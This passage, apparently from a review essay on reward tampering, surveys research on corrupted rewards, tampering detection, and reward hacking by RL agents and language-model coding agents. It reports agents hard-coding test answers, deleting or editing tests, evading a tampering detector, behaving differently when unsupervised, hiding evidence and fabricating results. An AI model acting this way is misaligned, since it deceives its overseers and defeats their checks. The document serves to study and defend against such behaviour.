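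Suppose the robot can get reports on the value of showering in three places, and it knows that at most one of them corrupts what it observes. In the shower, it gets a report that showering is worth 1. In the kitchen and the office, people tell it that showering is worth 0. If showering were worth 1, both the kitchen and the office would have to be corrupt, so the robot can conclude that showering is worth 0. With reports from only the shower and the kitchen, it could not tell which was wrong.

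If at most $q$ places are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each state from a place known to be safe or from more than $2q$ places. With more than $2q$ places, the true reports always outnumber the false ones. Everitt and colleagues use this condition to compare several ways of learning what people want. An agent that watches a person's choices learns mainly about states it could soon reach, which may be too few. Stories can describe any state and are available in many places. A supervisor can also evaluate a situation carefully after the agent has returned to the laboratory, where the designers have secured the sensors.

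The theorem assumes that whether a report is false depends on where the agent receives it, not on what the report is about. This is reasonable for a faulty sensor but less so for a supervisor who has never looked under the rug, because she will give the same wrong answer in every room. The model also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, and Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if that information is hidden or false.

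### Choosing at random among good options

When no second source of feedback is available, designers can limit how hard the agent optimises for observed reward. One way to do this is quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. In the simple version that Everitt and colleagues study, the agent explores every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least some threshold $\tau$, picks one at random and stays there. If false rewards are rare among the listed states, the agent will probably pick one whose observed reward is accurate.

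Suppose 1 of 1,000 states is corrupt, and high true rewards are at least as common as they would be if rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best threshold is then $1-\sqrt{1/1000}$, or about 0.97, which leaves at least 31 states on the list. Even if the corrupt state is among them and has a true reward of 0, the agent's average true reward is at least $(1-\sqrt{1/1000})^2\approx 0.94$.

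Everitt and colleagues tested the method in a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. The last column gives the calculated reward for choosing evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilising, $\tau=0.2$ | Quantilising, $\tau=0.5$ | Quantilising, $\tau=0.8$ | Even choice |
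|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent did much better when there were several goal tiles, with results close to what an even choice would give. With one goal tile, two of the three thresholds gave far less than 0.45, and Everitt and colleagues do not explain the gap. The results also varied widely between runs, as expected of an agent that picks one tile and stays on it.

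The method works less well when more of the attractive options are fakes. With four honest options and one fake, the agent chooses honestly 80 per cent of the time, but with four honest options and 36 fakes, the figure falls to 10 per cent. Choosing among plans instead of states can lower it further, because many plans may lead to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a general version that chooses among plans that get their reward from different states. This version needs far too much data and computation to run, and they offer it only as a theoretical definition.

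A quantilising agent also gives up some success on purpose. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent learned to circle in a lagoon hitting the same targets, which scored about 20 per cent more than winning. Everitt and colleagues speculate that a quantilising agent could give up that 20 per cent and choose among many winning strategies. The sacrifice would be much larger if faking scored ten times as much as honest work.

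### Asking about an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupling to single actions. An evaluator scores its approval of each action, taking the action's long-term consequences into account. The agent tries to get the highest approval at each step and ignores later approval.

The agent could propose each action, wait for the evaluator's score and only then act. The action could not affect its own score, but the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval gives similar protection without the wait. In each state $s$, the agent

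1. draws two actions independently from its current policy $\pi_\theta$, one ($a$) to take and one ($k$) to ask about;
2. takes $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$;
3. receives the evaluator's approval of $k$, which $a$ may have corrupted;
4. uses that approval to make $k$ more or less likely in future.

If $d(s,k)$ is the true approval and $c_{s'}$ is the amount that the corruption adds, the update is

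$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,\big(d(s,k)+c_{s'}\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s).$$

This is the REINFORCE rule applied to the action in the question. The corruption depends on $a$, which is independent of $k$, so its average contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=0.$$

The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so the policy cannot make every action more likely at once.

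For example, suppose the evaluator gives cleaning an approval of 1 and pressing a certain button an approval of 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the next score. The agent currently chooses each half the time. If it asks about the action it takes, cleaning scores 1 and pressing scores 10, so training favours pressing. If it draws the action it asks about separately from the action it takes, the bonus arrives half the time whichever action it asks about. Cleaning then averages 6 and pressing averages 5, the same difference of 1 as in the true approvals. The bonus still makes individual updates noisier.

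The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount whatever the question was. It fails if tampering replaces every score with a constant, because the scores then contain no information. It also fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score only for questions about themselves. If the button added 10 only to questions about pressing, and the agent pressed it half the time, pressing would average 5 and cleaning 1, so training would favour pressing. If the agent pressed it less than a tenth of the time, pressing would average less than 1 and training would make it rarer still. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a similar guarantee holds when such actions are unlikely enough at each step, but they leave it to later work.

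Approval also has to be accurate, and the evaluator has to judge what an action would have led to without seeing it happen. Decoupling therefore makes her rely less on observed results and more on her own understanding of the task. If she doesn't know that a particular cupboard would hide a mess, she may approve of moving the mess there.

### Tampering in a simulated world

In most simulations, the reward reaches the agent through a channel the agent cannot alter. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform that removes this protection. The platform stores each reward as the distance between two blocks that the agent can move in the simulated world. It measures tampering by comparing the value written to the blocks with the value the agent later reads. This measure cannot distinguish deliberate tampering from clumsiness, so Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing each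 agent with a baseline.

Uesato and colleagues tested their method on a task where the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and can unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the written and observed values ever differed by more than 10.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
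| Ordinary reward with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the secure channel gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent tampering rate is a rough estimate of how often tampering happens by accident. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched that rate. Much of the improvement over ordinary reward came from approval alone, because an agent that optimizes only for the current step gains nothing by travelling to the blocks. That agent collected apples as intended and tampered only when its route brought it close to the blocks.

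These results are good evidence that the method can work with neural networks, even in an environment that does not strictly satisfy the proof's condition. But the approvals came from a network that had learned the task through the secure channel, so the experiment did not test whether people could supply them. Training also took roughly 100 million steps, with two runs for each method.

The tampering detector did badly for a different reason. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on labelled examples of tampering, and it caught every episode of tampering by an ordinary agent it had never seen. They then trained a new agent, penalising it whenever the detector flagged tampering, and that agent learned to tamper undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. A detector used to penalise an agent during training becomes part of the evaluator, and training rewards any fake it misses.

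Even with a good detector, faking can be better rewarded than honest work. Suppose the detector catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of real successes. If a rejected attempt earns nothing, faking earns reward 10 per cent of the time, which beats honest work on any task where honest work succeeds less than 11 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining detectors with designs such as decoupled approval, so that training does not favour the fakes that get through. Designers can also use a detector to decide whether to release an agent. This works less well if they have already trained the agent against the detector, because the agent may only have learned to avoid detection.

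### Telling real successes from fake ones

Uesato and colleagues could label examples of tampering because they controlled the simulation. When a capable agent does work that people do not fully understand, nobody may know which successes are real. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for studying detection without such labels.

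Each example comes with several measurements of one event. When every measurement is positive, the example is a real positive if the event happened and a fake positive if it did not. The detector learns from a trusted set, where the measurements always match the truth, and a larger untrusted set, where they sometimes do not and the mismatches are not labeled. Its score is the probability that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

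Roger and colleagues first trained language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements, because predicting them well may require inferring whether the event happened. The third column of the table shows how well the models predicted whether all the measurements would be positive, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Collection | Event | Predicting the measurements | Detection of fake positives |
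|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond is still in a list after a short program has run | 0.93 | Four detectors beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | 0.91 | Three detectors beat the baselines |
| Text properties | A passage meets the last in a list of conditions | 0.75 | Two detectors beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | A program is correct, not merely able to pass its tests | 0.80 | No detector beat the baselines |

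The most obvious method is to train a classifier on the trusted set to recognise the event. But it may instead learn to recognise when all the measurements are positive, because that fits the trusted set equally well. Yudkowsky's agent faced the same ambiguity between an apricot and a button press. On the stories, one classifier trained this way did worse than chance because it had picked up a feature that was more common in the fakes.

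The better detectors mostly used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One probe is trained to detect tampering by separating trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. If an agent fakes two measurements out of three, the disagreement reveals a problem, and the probe may then detect similar activity in cases where all three agree. This probe was the best detector on the stories and the text properties. A second probe is trained to distinguish untrusted positives from trusted ones, on the assumption that fakes will look stranger than real successes. A third method removes the direction that represents "all measurements positive" from the model's activity, then trains a probe on what remains.

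Probes for failed tampering must be trained on failed attempts, and an agent that always faked every measurement successfully would leave none. The text and program collections contained no cases where a failed attempt left strong evidence, which may be one reason detection was harder there. With the programs, the models also had trouble judging whether the code was correct, even when Roger and colleagues trained them on the true answers, and a probe cannot find information that the model does not have.

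For the diamonds, it is unclear how close the best detectors came to the ceiling, which is the performance of a classifier trained on the true labels. Roger and colleagues write in their results that none came near it, but in their summary that four came close. They report a clear gap for the other three collections. They also created the fakes themselves, so no agent was trying to get past the detectors, which is a serious limitation given the REALab results.

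More recently, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) also got mixed results in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained detectors on models' internal features to flag examples that differed from the training examples. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the method may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

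### Whether a fake always leaves a difference

A model might predict that a camera in a vault will show a diamond, while also containing the information that the diamond will be gone. Christiano, Cotra and Xu used this example in a 2021 report to set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get the model to report that information. Belief-based reward also depends on solving this problem, because the event has to be read from the model's internal state.

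One approach is to examine how the model arrived at its prediction. In trusted cases, it predicts a picture of a diamond because there will be a diamond in front of the camera, while in a fake it predicts the same picture for another reason. The Alignment Research Center's post *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether a method could always detect such a difference with a reasonable amount of computation.

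The post's hardest example comes from number theory. To apply the Fermat test to a number $n$, one picks a random $a$ smaller than $n$ and checks whether

$$a^n\equiv a\pmod n,$$

meaning that $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. Most composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers, fail for some values of $a$. For instance, 15 passes with $a=4$ but fails with $a=2$. A few composites, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is $561=3\times 11\times 17$. It passes because none of its prime factors repeats, and subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560.

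Suppose people noticed that many numbers pass this test and explained it by saying that those numbers are prime. If they asked a computer for a random number that passes, they would nearly always get a prime. But if they asked for one above 3 that is also divisible by 3, no prime would qualify, and the computer would return a Carmichael number such as 561. Similarly, a predictor might usually forecast smiling faces because people will be happy, but a search for easy actions that lead to smiling faces could select ones that corrupt the camera.

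The Rabin–Miller test can distinguish primes from composite numbers like 561 that pass the Fermat test, because it also looks at square roots of 1. If $n$ is prime, the only square roots of 1 modulo $n$ are 1 and $-1$. But $67^2=4489=8\times 561+1$, so 67 is another square root of 1 modulo 561, and 561 must be composite. With $a=2$, the test finds 67 when it computes $2^{140}$ modulo 561. ARC is concerned that the Fermat test gives a learning algorithm no guidance on how to find this better test. People knew the Fermat test long before they had an efficient and reliable replacement, which came in the 1970s. Training might likewise produce a good predictor without producing any way to tell which of its predicted successes are real.

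If no efficient method could tell distinct mechanisms apart, rewarding a model for honest answers would not help, because training could not find a way to produce them. Studying the model's internal workings would not help either. The post reported no known function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known way to tell them apart. It treated this as weak evidence that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently, partly because "distinct mechanism" had no precise definition. It put the chance at about 20 per cent that some formal version of this claim was both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

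The analogy suggests that detecting tampering isn't guaranteed to be possible, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary tampering is this hard to detect. A robot that covers a mess has usually planned to do so, and that plan may be easier to recognise than a coincidence among the factors of a number. ARC suggests making sensors robust enough that random actions would almost never fool them. An agent could then fool them only by trying to, and designers could look for signs that it had tried.

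### What another sensor adds

Installing more sensors is often easier than interpreting a neural network. Suppose each sensor always gives "yes" when the office is clean and wrongly gives "yes" 10 per cent of the time when it is dirty. The table shows the credence that the office is clean after every sensor has given "yes", starting from 0.5. In the middle column, the errors are independent. In the last column, there is also a 5 per cent chance, whenever the office is dirty, that a single action has fooled all the sensors.

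| Number of sensors | Independent errors | 5 per cent chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.873 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.944 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| 10 | more than 0.999 | 0.952 |

A second sensor helps in both cases, but when the sensors share a failure, further sensors soon add almost nothing. The 5 per cent is also unlikely to stay fixed, because if the shared failure earns reward, training can make the agent cause it more often. Once the agent causes it every time the office is dirty, an evaluator who knows this will still put the probability that the office is clean at 0.5 after ten sensors report "yes", while one who assumes independent errors will be almost certain that it is clean.

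The number of separate things the agent would have to do to fake success therefore matters more than the number of sensors. Suppose cleaning takes the robot 6 units of effort and fooling one sensor takes 2. With four separate sensors, faking takes 8, so the robot does better to clean. But if all four send their readings through one computer that takes 5 to alter, faking again takes less effort than cleaning, however many sensors the designers add. Two cameras pointed at the same floor have a similar weakness, since one rug hides the mess from both. A camera and a scale under the rug would be harder to fool together.

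The majority rule of Everitt and colleagues has the same limit. With five sensors, three accurate ones can outvote two false ones, but the rule fails if a single action corrupts all five. Designers could require every sensor to agree, which would force the agent to fool all of them. But if each sensor independently recognised a clean office 90 per cent of the time, all five would recognise it only 59 per cent of the time, while a majority would do so 99 per cent of the time. The stricter rule would therefore reject much honest work, which makes faking relatively more attractive.

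Extra sensors can make the evidence less reliable if the agent chooses which readings to pass on. With ten independent sensors of the kind in the table, at least one gives a false "yes" for a dirty office 65 per cent of the time. The agent can then mislead the evaluator by reporting only that sensor, without faking any reading. The evaluator needs to read all the sensors or choose for herself which to read.

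Disagreement between sensors is useful because it shows where to look. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) applies this to panels of AI judges that score a language model's answers. The proposed method puts the judges' scores on a common scale, finds the prompts on which they disagree most, and uses those for further training. Judges might disagree only because a prompt is hard, so the method includes a comparison with prompts that have similar scores but were not selected for disagreement. The method would miss a blind spot shared by all the judges, because they would not disagree there.

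Designers can also make a test harder to prepare for. Arms inspectors need to know that nobody has altered their radiation detectors to hide a treaty violation. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) describes running a detector at many random settings and comparing the results with those from another detector of the same type. Someone who had altered the detector would have to produce plausible results at settings they could not predict. If they were prepared for 5 per cent of the settings, three chosen at random would all be among those about once in 8,000 tries. However, differences in manufacturing and wear also change the results, and inspectors must not mistake these for tampering.

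ARC gives several reasons to be hopeful about redundant sensors. Other AI systems could help design them and look for weaknesses. The designers would only need a way to judge whether a particular record might be the result of tampering, rather than a perfect alarm, and they could reject anything suspicious. But if a sensor's reading is whatever ends up in a database, an agent that gained control of the database could erase every trace of tampering. ARC also worries about relying on a situation in which the most capable systems would tamper if they could and are stopped only because the defenders are stronger.

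A single check that the agent cannot influence can be more useful than many checks that it can influence, but checks of the first kind are often expensive. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and has found a way to inflate the calculated value of assets that are hard to price. Selling all the assets would reveal their true value, but would cost the firm too much to do regularly. The firm could instead sell a few assets chosen at random. If a fifth of them were worthless, selling ten would expose at least one about 89 per cent of the time, provided the AI could not influence the choice or the sale price.

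## What trained systems do with the evidence that scores them

Before REALab, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) described a simulation in which a trained agent could tamper with its own evidence. The agent waters tomato plants in a small grid by walking over them. At each step, every watered plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out, and the agent gets reward for each plant that looks watered. If the agent steps into a cell containing a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head and every plant looks watered, although the dry ones are still dry.

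The agent's reward is the observed score, which counts the plants that look watered. A true score, hidden from the agent, counts those that are actually watered. Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent reinforcement-learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. Both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants, so they got high observed scores and poor true ones.

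Leike and colleagues ask how an agent is supposed to know that the bucket is not a clever solution, such as turning on a sprinkler. A program that could learn only from the grid and the reward could not know this. The result therefore fits Ring and Orseau's argument about reward-seeking agents, but it does not show what an agent would do if it already knew something about buckets and tomatoes.

### Language models on the tomato grid

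In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) presented the same grids as text to four language models that had not been trained on them. Each model chose one move at a time, for up to 50 steps per episode. The table gives the average scores for watering tomatoes.

| Model | Observed score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
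| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

GPT-5-mini had the highest observed score and the lowest true one. Qwen3-235B-Instruct gained nothing from the bucket and watered the most plants. All four models scored well below what Çağatan and Zhao estimate an agent could get, which is about 55 on the observed score and 15 on the true one.

Çağatan and Zhao describe the gaps as consistent with exploiting the observation channel and count them among their examples of models gaming a specification. But their prompts gave each model only the grid, its own symbol, its recent moves and the available actions. The prompts stated no goal and showed no reward, so the models could not have known that the bucket raised a score. A model that entered the bucket cell while exploring would have produced the same kind of gap. On another grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high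 true score for not resisting shutdown, but Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

They tested whether the missing goal explained the poor results on a different grid, Boat Race. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its true score from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without that instruction, and they conclude that the prompt is not the main problem. However, stating the goal closed more than half of the gap between the two models' scores. A similar instruction to keep the tomatoes watered might have changed the results in the table considerably.

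### Training on the observed score

Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to maximise the observed score. Two of the training grids have separate observed and true scores, but they did not train the models on the tomato grid.

In the Absent Supervisor grid, the agent can reach a goal by a short path across a penalty tile or a longer path around it. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether she is there. The agent loses 30 points for crossing the tile only if she is present, but the true score subtracts the 30 points either way.

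Before training, the models did very badly on both the observed score and the true score. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed score of about 25 and a true score of about 10 in two of three runs. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed score of about 40 and a true score of about 25, although its training had not finished. For both models, the observed score was about 15 points higher than the true score, as expected from an agent that always crosses the tile when the supervisor is absent.

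The two models seem to behave differently when the supervisor is present. Suppose reaching the goal is worth about 40 points by either path. An agent that always crosses the tile would average 25 on the observed score and 10 on the true score, like the smaller model. An agent that crosses only when the supervisor is absent would average 40 on the observed score and 25 on the true score, like the larger model. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the larger model learned to avoid the tile only when the supervisor is watching.

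In Boat Race, the agent gets reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. All the trained models learned to step back and forth on a single arrow. The two largest models ended with an observed score of about 22 and a true score near 0.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways to prevent these results:

- they gave the model credit for individual steps instead of whole episodes;
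- they told it to consider parts of the grid it had not explored;
- they showed it its last ten moves instead of its last two;
- they added a bonus for less predictable output.

None of these changes worked. The instruction to explore only delayed the exploit, and a larger bonus for unpredictable output made the model incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration, saying the models settled on an easy source of reward before trying the intended behaviour.

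More exploration would probably not have taught the agents the intended behaviour, because it earns little or no more observed score than the alternatives. Leike and colleagues point out that stepping back and forth earns as much as completing laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and got an observed score of 24, hardly more than the trained models got for going nowhere. In the Absent Supervisor grid, the longer path can only lower the observed score when nobody is watching. An agent that explored thoroughly would discover this too, so the designers would have to change the reward to change what it learns.

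### Programs that pass their tests

For a coding agent, the event is usually a correct program and the observation is a test result. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) adapted 154 difficult programming problems to make this result easy to fake. The agent can read and edit every file in its folder, which contains the problem, a file for its solution, some test cases with their answers, and the script that runs the tests. Gabor and colleagues withheld 30 per cent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and did not tell the agent about them.

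They tested three commercial agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which rejected some correct programs or broke the problem's rules. The first six rows of the table cover the other 145 problems.

| What the agent did | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
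| Solved the problem honestly | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Tried honestly and failed | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded answers to test cases | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Wrote a partial solution that suits the tests | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Hard-coded answers, on the nine faulty problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

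An agent can pass tests without a correct program by changing the tests or by hard-coding answers, which means writing the expected output for a particular test into the program. Both are clear cases of false confirmation. They were rare on the sound problems, where each agent did one or the other between one and three times. On the faulty problems, where faking was often the only way to pass the tests, the agents hard-coded answers in two to four cases out of nine. Nine problems are too few for a reliable comparison between agents.

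Partial solutions are harder to classify. A program may work properly for small inputs but always return 0 for large ones. It will pass if the tests contain few large inputs or if 0 is usually correct. Claude Code wrote partial solutions for 30 of the 145 problems, and three of them passed even the withheld tests. Gabor and colleagues do not count these as reward hacking, since such a program may be the best that an agent can manage. GPT-5, which they used as a judge, flagged 4.5 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions as strict reward hacking. The figure rises to 25.3 per cent if partial solutions are included.

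Developers' own figures raise the same question of definition. Gabor and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document reporting the company's tests of the model, including coding tasks it considers prone to reward hacking. On these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 failed the withheld tests 5 per cent of the time, but a classifier flagged 14 per cent of its work. The figure for Sonnet 4.5 was 1 per cent by both methods. Gabor and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's classifier flags partial solutions.

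A language model that judged the finished code detected cheating better than the withheld tests did. On the sound problems, GPT-5 as the judge wrongly flagged one program and missed no known case of cheating. The withheld tests missed the three partial solutions that passed, and they flagged some honest programs that failed on an unusual input. This comparison includes only 12 confirmed cases of cheating, and contest problems are short and easy to read. The coding agents had not trained against these judges, whereas Uesato and colleagues' agent learned to get past a tampering detector that penalised it.

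### Harder tasks and newer models

Gabor and colleagues later added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found no clear trend in reward hacking over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as capability increased. The researchers caution that reward hacking may have moved to harder tasks, because a model gains little by faking a solution it can easily write.

Rogero's survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), reports mixed results on whether more capable models do more reward hacking. One benchmark found that they do less. Two other studies found that they do more, except for GPT models in one study and Claude models in the other. Differences in task difficulty could explain some of this disagreement. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses realistic tasks with several linked steps, each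 of which the agent can do honestly or by a shortcut. According to Rogero, Thaman found that models that do not cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions.

Rogero also reports much higher rates than EvilGenie's on some recent tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. Cursor, which makes coding software, used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of software problems. The reviewing model classified 63 per cent of the successful attempts as ones where Claude had retrieved a known solution. At that rate, an agent that passed 80 out of 100 problems would have solved only about 30 of them itself.

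Whether a retrieved solution is a false confirmation depends on which event the test is supposed to confirm. If someone wants her software repaired, a copied repair that works achieves that. But the passed test would mislead her if she wanted to know whether the model can repair software that nobody has repaired before.

Instructions may do little to prevent cheating. In a 2025 METR experiment that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80 per cent of its runs. The rate was still 80 per cent when METR added "Please do not cheat", and 70 per cent with "Please do not reward hack". It rose to 95 per cent when METR asked the model to use methods the task's designer probably intended. The differences between these rates may be partly due to chance.

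Rates like these are difficult to compare because each study uses its own judges and definitions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes building known exploits into a task so that a program can automatically record each time an agent uses one. This removes the need for a judge to interpret the agent's work, but it can count only the exploits the designers included.

### What cheating does to a capability estimate

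A spoofed score also makes it harder to find out what a model can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

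METR normally counts an attempt that involves cheating as a failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. If those attempts count as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. When METR excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

Each estimate depends on an assumption about how Sol would have done without cheating. Counting cheated attempts as failures assumes Sol would have failed those tasks, although it may have been able to solve some of them, while counting them as successes assumes it would have solved them all. Leaving the attempts out would be reasonable if Sol cheated on tasks at random, but doing so left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Even the estimate of 11.3 hours could be too high, since any cheating METR did not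 detect counts as success.

The longest estimates would be unreliable even for a model that didn't cheat. The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a figure of 270 hours is far beyond the range the tasks cover. An estimate of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

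METR concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. Sol may have cheated on those benchmarks too, but cheating would normally raise a score, so scores that are not exceptionally high are still some evidence against exceptional ability.

### Checks not run and failures left out

All these findings concern false confirmation, or answers that the agent obtained in a forbidden way. A coding agent can also avoid evidence of failure by not running a test, omitting a failure from its report, or declaring success without checking. The user may then wrongly believe that the program works, even though every observation she has received is genuine.

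EvilGenie does not measure omissions, because its judge reads the problem and the finished program and cannot tell which tests the agent ran or what it told the user. In the closest case, Gemini CLI deleted the test file on five of the sound problems after its program had passed. The programs were correct, and Gabor and colleagues think that it had learned to clean up test files. The deletions could cause trouble for somebody rerunning the tests, but they did not hide a failure. METR's definition of cheating for its software tasks also leaves out most omissions, since it covers exploiting a fault in the test environment and using a strategy that the task forbids.

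The research organisation Transluce examined users' real coding sessions for "overselling" (lying about whether a task succeeded) and "monitor evasion" (weakening a process for monitoring or review). According to Rogero's summary, it found high rates of both, and nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts contained behaviour that was flagrant or had serious consequences. The behaviour is therefore not limited to benchmarks.

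However, both categories can include avoided and faked observations. An agent oversells its work if it claims success after skipping the tests, which avoids a disconfirming observation, or if it invents a passing result. An agent might also weaken a review by switching it off or by giving it altered records. The totals alone therefore do not show designers how much it would help to require agents to run every test.

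METR's evaluation of Sol reports that the model tended to conceal misbehaviour, and that incidents inside OpenAI included attempts to get another copy of a model to hide evidence. R&D World quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which acknowledges cases of "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". Hiding evidence keeps a disconfirming observation from the evaluator, as in Lang and colleagues' account of deceptive inflation, while fabricating a result gives the evaluator false confirmation. These reports establish that both happen, but not how often.

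The studies described here therefore provide less evidence of avoidance than of faking. Avoidance is also harder to measure, because skipping a test doesn't leave a changed file as editing one does, and an agent may skip a test simply to save time. Researchers could run the skipped tests afterwards. If 40 per cent of them would have failed, compared with 10 per cent of the tests the agent chose to run that failed the first time, this would suggest that it avoided tests it expected to fail. But an agent saving time would skip slow tests, which might also fail more often, so a fair comparison would need tests that are equally quick to run.

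### Whether these systems aim at the evaluator

A model can fake a test result without thinking about who will see it. For example, it might mark difficult tests to be skipped out of habit, because this worked in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model forms a belief about what its evaluator (the "grader") rewards and changes its behaviour to match.

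In one example, someone asks a model for a random odd number, but the prompt also contains stray text about a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should satisfy the grader and answers 4.

Written reasoning is not a dependable measure of reward-seeking, because a model can act on a belief about its evaluator without writing it down. Models can also distrust claims that researchers put in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, instead change what the model believes through training:

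1. They write two sets of artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook pages. In one set, the grader rewards a certain feature of the model's work, and another authority prefers the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences.
2. They train one copy of the model on each set.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and measure how often each produces the feature.

The other authority may be the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. If $G_f$ means that the grader prefers feature $f$, $D_{\neg f}$ means that the other authority prefers its opposite, and $r_f$ is the rate at which a copy produces $f$ instead of its opposite, then

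$$\text{grader gap}=r_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-r_f(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

One coding feature was the use of list comprehensions, a compact alternative to loops. Suppose one copy of the model believes that the grader prefers them and users do not, and the other copy believes the reverse. If the first copy uses them 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the grader gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about 0, and one that followed users' preferences would have a negative gap.

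The documents state that the user wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. This conflict is necessary because a model might otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards, and follow the grader to please the user.

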